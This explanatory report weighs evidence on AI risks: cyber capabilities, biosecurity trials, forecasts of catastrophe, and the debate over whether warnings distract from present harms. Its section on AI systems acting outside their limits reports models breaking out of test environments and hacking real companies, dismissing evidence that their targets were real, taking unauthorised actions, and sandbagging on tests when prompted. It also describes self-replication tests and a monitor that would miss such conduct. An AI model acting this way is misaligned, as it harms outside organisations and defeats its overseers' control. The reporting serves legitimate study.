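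Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company cited the model's hacking ability as its reason for restricting access to selected organisations, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished the skill of finding a flaw in software from that of working out how to exploit a known one.

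Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the model seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of that trend. In one of UK AISI's simulated attacks on a network, Mythos Preview succeeded fully in three of ten attempts, and no other model had succeeded at all.

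The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools.

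UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found that the model was more capable than earlier ones. However, Quinn, a technology journalist, notes that the institute could not tell whether it could attack well-defended systems. The evidence on Mythos Preview should raise estimates of the damage AI-assisted attacks could do, more for neglected networks than for well-protected ones, but it is little help in estimating the damage they have already done. AI-assisted cyberattacks are now an observed harm, but nobody has measured how much AI has added to the total harm from cyberattacks.

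### AI systems acting outside their limits

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips and that turned the whole Earth into paperclip factories. The story illustrates how a system could do enormous harm by pursuing an ordinary task without regard for anything else, but not how likely anyone is to build such a system.

Laboratory evidence came two decades later. UK AISI tests whether models can copy themselves to other computers, which a system would probably need to do to escape human control for long. The success rate on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also deliberately underperform on a test when researchers prompted them to. The institute had seen no model attempt either without prompting. It also thought self-copying was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, according to Transformer's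 *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. These results justified only a small increase in concern about loss of control, because they showed only some of the necessary skills, in simplified settings.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises, and the company later found a fourth incident. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026)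 reported similar incidents involving Meta and Google models.

In one reading, these were testing errors that did limited harm. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic had also removed the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In the incident that Anthropic first judged the most serious, a model gained access to several hundred rows of an organisation's data. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, regards the incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic as failures of containment, which familiar security practices should prevent. Anthropic's first account similarly described its incidents as closer to operational failure than to a fault in the models.

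In the other reading, they are an early sign of a larger danger. After a closer investigation, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation in September and judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. But when researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that it was not, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this severe. One of the company's newer monitors would also have missed the incident, because it relied on the model's stated reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

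The testing errors explain how Anthropic's models got online, but not why they kept attacking. They also don't explain every case. OpenAI's models had no open connection but broke out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

Treating these events as attempts to escape human control also goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Anthropic was judging its own product, and METR has since agreed to investigate independently. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after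 correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one.

A reasonable person should now be much more confident that capable AI agents will sometimes cross limits when containment fails, because four developers have seen it happen. The timing of the disclosures, so many within weeks, is less informative, because OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for incidents, and one that it found dated from January. Estimates of the chance of a lasting loss of control should rise by much less. Such a loss would require further steps, such as a model surviving outside its developer's computers despite efforts to shut it down, which did not happen in any of these incidents.

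### Help with biological weapons

No one has documented an epidemic that a person caused with AI's help, so estimates of this risk depend on expert judgement and controlled tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports how 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

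Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters after o3's result. Their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, not the 1.5% yearly risk that the earlier forecast might suggest. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different members and the second also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, AI passing the test five years early is evidence about the test as well as about AI, since experts who imagined AI passing it in the 2030s may have assumed that it would by then be much more useful in a laboratory.

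*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that usefulness. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that model parts of producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading AI models that lacked some of the usual safeguards. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict what share of each group would complete the three core tasks.

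| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to reach its score on the virology test later than it did, and then overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory. AI may still have helped in the trial. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and in a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

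So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A non-significant result was therefore 64% likely if AI doubled the odds and about 95% likely if it had no effect. Given that ratio of 0.67, the result alone should reduce a person's odds on a doubling, compared with no effect, by only a third. For a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the reduction is about 70%.

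The forecasters' revisions were similarly modest. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

A reanalysis in November 2026 gives a reason to reverse some of that fall. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined one task that only 12 people in the AI group completed. The original coding implied that 56 had planned it correctly, which put the success rate at the practical stage at 21%, so most seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill. But according to the participants' notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, which puts the rate at up to 41%. AI models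 had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

Evidence from computer-based work is stronger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy a little more than threefold, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. In UK AISI's tests, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan. The institute also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but it had not yet published most of those results.

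Researchers still disagree about how much practical experience matters. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection against them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that people with some university training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. Half of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial came from biological fields, and on the one task where the researchers could check, those with more biology experience did not clearly gain more from AI. But the trial is a weak test of whether experience helps, because most participants had little experience of any kind.

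Trials also become outdated quickly. METR (2026) notes that developers released four leading models while the 2025 trial was running. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial by an AI developer in which novices only wrote plans, and the company's laboratory trials were still at an early stage. The 2025 trial is still good evidence that the models of that summer gave novices limited practical help, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

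### GPT-2, a feared harm that did not follow

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a distant predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. The company said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and released larger versions in stages while outside researchers studied the risks. When it released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

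The delay in releasing GPT-2 cannot explain why mass misuse failed to appear. Two graduate students published their own copy of the model in August 2019, and anyone could download the original after November. The better explanation is that GPT-2 added little to what spammers could already do. Its text often lost coherence after a few paragraphs, and people could already write short deceptive messages cheaply without it.

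The prediction that GPT-2 would be misused on a mass scale was partly right about the kind of harm but alarmist about the timing. Fraudsters and propagandists adopted AI-written text some years later, when models were far better. The prediction rested on an argument and on samples of fluent text, with no realistic test of whether GPT-2 would help a spammer.

That false alarm is a reason to discount a developer's warning when the developer offers no evidence to support it. It should count for much less against the warning about Mythos Preview, which outside benchmarks and government tests partly supported.

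### Why is "not yet observed" weak evidence?

The absence of a harm is informative only if the harm would probably have appeared by now. Suppose that if mass misuse of GPT-2 was a real threat, it had a 90% chance of becoming obvious within a year. A year without obvious misuse would then have been 10% likely if the threat was real and almost certain if it wasn't, so such a year should have cut the odds that the threat was real by a factor of about ten.

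The same reasoning gives a very different answer for epidemics. About 20 months passed between o3's result in April 2025 and December 2026. The chance of seeing no human-caused epidemic in that time would have been 97.5% at a constant yearly risk of 1.5%, and 99.5% at a constant yearly risk of 0.3%. The ratio of these chances is 0.98, so the lack of an epidemic should hardly change anyone's view of which risk figure is right.

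This problem is worse for new capabilities, because few people may have had the chance to misuse them. Attackers need time to learn what a new model can do, and safeguards may keep them from using its full abilities. Sceptics of the warnings about Mythos Preview pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on some tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. But a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence of what would happen if a model of the same strength became available without safeguards.

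Some harms occur without anyone noticing. When Anthropic contacted the organisations whose systems its models had entered, neither of the first two it reached had detected the intrusion. Before July 2026, there was no public record of Claude breaking into an outside company's systems during a test, although it had already happened.

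## How likely do forecasters think catastrophe is, and what can the numbers bear?

Recent estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe run from less than 1% to more than 20%. Part of that range reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from people using "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes.

LEAP, the panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, uses some of the most precise definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth round of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland put similar questions to 272 experts using the Delphi method. People at AI companies also give figures when asked for their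 "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave one in September 2025, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports another from Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team.

| Who | What would have to happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (median) | AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years | 2030 | 0.3% |
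| | | 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO (median of four AI models) | At least 10% of all people die, with AI as the immediate cause | 2030 | 0.47% |
| | | 2050 | 6% |
| LEAP experts (median) | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| MIT study (mean) | A particular risk kills over a million people, costs over $100 billion or does comparable harm to, say, democracy | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
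| Hubinger | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |

Amodei's figure is the vaguest. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term p(doom), then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Those figures leave no room for a middling future, so he was probably giving a rough sense of the stakes. Nobody could score the forecast, because he gave no date and no threshold for what counts as going badly. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restates it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

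Hubinger estimated the chance that AI causes extinction within ten years, which would almost certainly meet LEAP's definition of a catastrophe. Different definitions therefore cannot explain why his figure is so much higher than LEAP's. He must put the chance of a catastrophe, as LEAP defines it, above 10% within ten years, while the median LEAP expert puts it at 2% by 2050.

### Two surveys that are closer than they look

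An event could meet the MIT study's threshold for catastrophe without killing anyone. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough, and Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005. Global democratic collapse would also have counted. But Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summed up the result as a one-in-five chance that AI would, within five years, acquire the means to build dangerous weapons or do mass harm "that could kill millions".

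The experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. Assuming companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, both estimates fell to 12%, though none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

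The closest LEAP question is about an event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031. The same calculation for superforecasters, whose median was 70%, gives about 17%. On these more similar questions, the experts' estimates are 21% in the MIT study and about 15% in LEAP. Comparing the MIT study's 21% with LEAP's 0.3% would suggest that the two groups of experts disagreed by a factor of 70.

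The 15% is approximate, because the product of medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event at 90%, 62% and 20%, and the chance that it comes early, if it happens, at 10%, 25% and 60%. Multiplying the medians gives 15.5%, but multiplying each expert's two answers gives 9%, 15.5% and 12%, with a median of 12%.

The MIT experts also seem more worried than the two percentages suggest. A plane crash that killed 50 people could count for LEAP but not for the MIT study, so LEAP's figure should be higher if the groups agree. Each MIT figure also covers only one risk, and the chance that at least one of the 24 occurs must be at least as high as the highest figure. Treating eighteen risks of 10% each as independent would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but that would be wrong because a single AI-assisted cyberattack could count under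 several of the study's headings.

Differences in method may explain some of the remaining gap. The MIT researchers reported averages rather than medians, and a few high answers can raise an average a lot. They also recruited people who work on risks from AI, some of whom volunteered, and asked them only about risks in their own fields. LEAP's experts include economists and people in the AI industry.

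### What makes the estimates rise

LEAP's estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in its rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

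Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. These differences do not show how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce the risk, since a world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between countries.

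For the smaller event, forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. If progress is rapid, the experts also saw roughly a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two (China and Russia) today.

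The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects weekly forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Each model does its own web research before giving its probabilities. For 2050, the September forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The estimated risk by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast.

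AIRO's and LEAP's estimates are close for 2030 but differ threefold for 2050. The similar estimates for 2030 only weakly confirm each other, because AI models that search the web can find LEAP's published results. The four models also come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI systems have matched superforecasters only on short-term questions, which is little evidence that they can judge the risk in 2050.

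### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argue that governments should not base policy on such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past data, a theory or a track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk of extinction caused by AI can't be estimated the way the risk of car accidents or asteroid impacts can. Car insurers have data on past accidents. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of recorded small ones, and use physics to estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. In their view, extinction caused by AI resembles nothing in the past and depends on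 technology and politics that nobody can model in this way. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear.

The remaining way to judge a forecast is by the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows an event's true probability and another who also knows it but never gives less than 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two forecast different sets of events of all kinds, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first was better, and about a hundred million for the logarithmic score.

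These numbers are so large because the tests mix a few rare events with many ordinary ones, and luck on the ordinary ones hides the difference. A test that used only rare events would be far quicker. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 2,000 unrelated events whose true chances average 0.5%. About 10 will happen, while the forecasts imply 20, and a gap that large would rarely be due to chance. Researchers can therefore find out whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general, but not whether they exaggerate the risk of extinction, which may be unlike anything in the test.

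In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants' short-run records were little help in judging their long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had answers with their views on long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, but not their advice that anyone who does use these numbers should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. The test is weak, because it covered only 38 questions and the groups of participants were about equally accurate. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) note that superforecasting research aimed to help intelligence analysts, which required questions with quick answers, and was never meant to assess extreme risks.

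The tournament's participants also disagreed widely. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

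Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but they leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they say the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. A rule about who must justify a policy isn't evidence about the size of the risk. One reader replied to the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it.

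### Do decisions need a probability anyway?

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, whether or not they have an estimate of its probability. A risk analyst quoted in Marcus's newsletter argues that p(doom) matters only in relation to specific decisions, so the first step is to find the probability at which a decision would change. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss. On average it pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 0.2%, since half of 0.2% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. A government that rejects the safeguard because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%.

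This reply makes the forecaster's job easier, because the government only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 0.2%, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody has the evidence to say which.

### Looking for early signs

Forecasters can also look for earlier events that would change their estimates. In work that began in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such events using "conditional trees", which link an early event to a later risk. Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 4% and the chance that AI will pass a test for a dangerous capability by 2030 at 20%. If she would raise her risk estimate to 12% after a pass, she should lower it to 2% after a failure, because 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%. If she says she would stay at 4% after a failure, her answers are inconsistent, and she can discover this without waiting until 2030.

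Early events may do little to settle the largest disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups, a concerned group that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, in expectation, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the concerned group seeing a 40% chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity and the sceptics 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon such harm might come.

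A conditional forecast can also prove unreliable when its condition comes true. After AI matched top virologists on a test, a panel estimated the epidemic risk to be well below what the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier biosecurity survey had implied for that case.

LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime are easier to check, because the FBI publishes reported losses every year. Losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

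| Median expert's forecast of losses reported to the FBI | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

If losses kept doubling every three years, as they did between 2022 and 2025, they would reach about $42 billion in 2028 and $84 billion in 2031. The median expert expects less than that for 2031 even with rapid progress, though the experts saw a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in that scenario. Early figures above both columns would suggest that the experts underestimated the growth of cybercrime, but would not show how much of it AI caused.

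The panel also saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Pricing events that have never happened

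Insurers sometimes have to put figures on disasters that have no precedent. In 2024, the US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025, *Dark Speculation*). The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar process for AI. One team would write detailed scenarios of catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise regularly. Carpenter and colleagues want to correct what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. An analyst who relied entirely on past losses would give a new kind of disaster a probability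 of zero.

They want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This makes sense because a vivid story tends to feel more likely than it is, and its writers may be the worst judges of its probability.

In the simplest version of their model, the expected yearly loss is the number of events expected each year multiplied by the average loss per event. If an AI-caused blackout would cost $50 billion, the expected loss is $500 million a year at a 1% annual chance and $50 million at 0.1%. The Atlanta exercise helps estimate only the cost, because insurers had to assume that the bomb had gone off. Terrorism insurance in the United States also relies on a government promise to cover part of very large losses. So the example shows that people can usefully estimate the damage from an unprecedented event, but it is much weaker evidence that they can estimate its probability.

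### Separating chance from ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability hides how much the forecaster doesn't know. He imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you know of only one star on the six sides, so the evidence supports a probability of at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the probability could be as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between the two comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

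Lohn proposes that experts divide their view of a catastrophe into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. The probability is then C/(C + N). An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 gives a probability of 25%, claims to know everything relevant and has strong evidence of danger. An expert with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 also gives 25%, but is almost entirely ignorant and has hardly any evidence either way.

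Lohn therefore suggests that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers could show whether two people disagree about the evidence or only about how much they don't know.

Lohn's method for combining experts' answers is less convincing, because the result depends heavily on how an analyst interprets them. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the analyst treats them as Belief that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce strange and varied results, and that his quantities are as hard to estimate accurately as probabilities.

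### Why people misjudge tiny probabilities

People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen. But when asked to think about it, they tend to overestimate its chance, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, in which the 2022 tournament's organisers describe their plans. A survey about extinction may therefore raise respondents' estimates of how likely it is.

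The format of the answer can matter even more. In a discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader pointed out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. Someone who considers a risk remote may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage, but could as easily write "1 in a million". An institute employee was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it was probably smaller among experts, who mostly had settled views, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The MIT study's format could have had a similar effect. An expert who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% but assigned it one of the 100 points would have overstated it a hundredfold.

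One remedy is to put familiar risks on the same scale, so people can judge whether extinction is more or less likely than dying in a car crash. Another is to ask the same question in two ways, such as the risk per year and the risk over a decade. A constant risk of 0.1% a year is about 1% over a decade, so a person who answers 1% to both questions probably has no precise number in mind.

Forecasts of extinction are harder to score, since nobody would survive to reward a correct one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people can now predict the group's answer by looking up the previous median. Such scores may encourage careful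 work, but they measure knowledge of other people's opinions rather than of the risk.

Combining tiny probabilities is also difficult. If five forecasters say 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.1% and the average is 2.2%. The average is the right figure for calculating expected deaths if each forecaster is equally likely to be correct, but nearly all of it comes from the 10% forecast. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty is this wide. Publishing the whole spread of answers is better than publishing a single figure.

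### What the numbers can support

These estimates can support rough claims about how likely catastrophes are. The median LEAP expert considers an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage about 30 times as likely by 2050 as one that kills a tenth of humanity. Changing the question wording or the panel probably wouldn't eliminate a gap that large. The order of magnitude is much less certain for extinction risk, on which thoughtful people's estimates still differ by more than a factor of 100.

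The forecasts can also support some rankings. LEAP's experts expect more risk if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly, and the MIT experts expect less harm if companies and governments take precautions. But the MIT study can't show whether dangerous capabilities (21.5%) are a greater risk than concentration of power (18%), because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (16.9% to 26.4% and 12.1% to 24.8%).

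Repeated forecasts can show the direction of change if the question and the forecasters stay the same. AIRO always uses the highest-scoring eligible models, so adding a new model could make its estimate jump even if nothing else has changed. The institute could detect this by running the old and new models together for a few weeks.

Forecasters' probabilities cannot support a precise comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a $5 trillion programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by a tenth. If the chance is 0.12%, the programme saves 96,000 lives on average, at about $52 million each. If it is 20%, the programme saves 16 million lives, at about $310,000 each. US regulators typically value preventing a death at somewhat over $10 million, so the programme would seem worth its cost only at the higher of the two probabilities.

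## What separates calibrated concern from alarmism in public debate?

Most people never read forecasting surveys and instead learn about harms from AI through headlines, open letters and interviews, where a vivid story can get more attention than a probability. Much of the debate since 2023 has been about whether warnings of future catastrophe take attention away from the harms AI already causes and make them harder to deal with.

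### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, named after their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what AI products can do and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines.

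*Nature*'s editors took a similar position in a June 2023 editorial, writing that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price (2024) quotes and criticises the editorial in *Big bang, low bar*.

Price, a philosopher, replies that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. At the managers' rate, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

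Price's rule helps people decide which risks to investigate, but it doesn't make any of those risks more probable. He considers the objection that people would have to take any sufficiently horrifying story seriously, and answers that experts' estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny, though those estimates are disputed.

Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that present and future harms have the same causes. One is that developers can't reliably make a system do what they intend, as with the hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs. Another is that organisations rush to use AI and face few consequences when it goes wrong. The Dutch tax authority, for instance, wrongly accused families of fraud using automated risk profiles, and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. Brauner and Chan propose remedies for both kinds of harm, including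 independent audits and public oversight of computing power.

Shared causes don't remove all competition for money and staff. An auditor who checks a bank's loan decisions needs different data and skills from one who tests whether a model could help make a virus. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

### An experiment on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group saw five headlines with opening lines about AI threatening humanity's survival. Other groups saw headlines about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes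 were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

If warnings about survival distract people, those who read them should give immediate risks lower ratings than the control group does.

| Effect of headlines about existential risk | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
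| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the −0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment does not rule out a small distraction effect, since its margin of error includes a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. In all the groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

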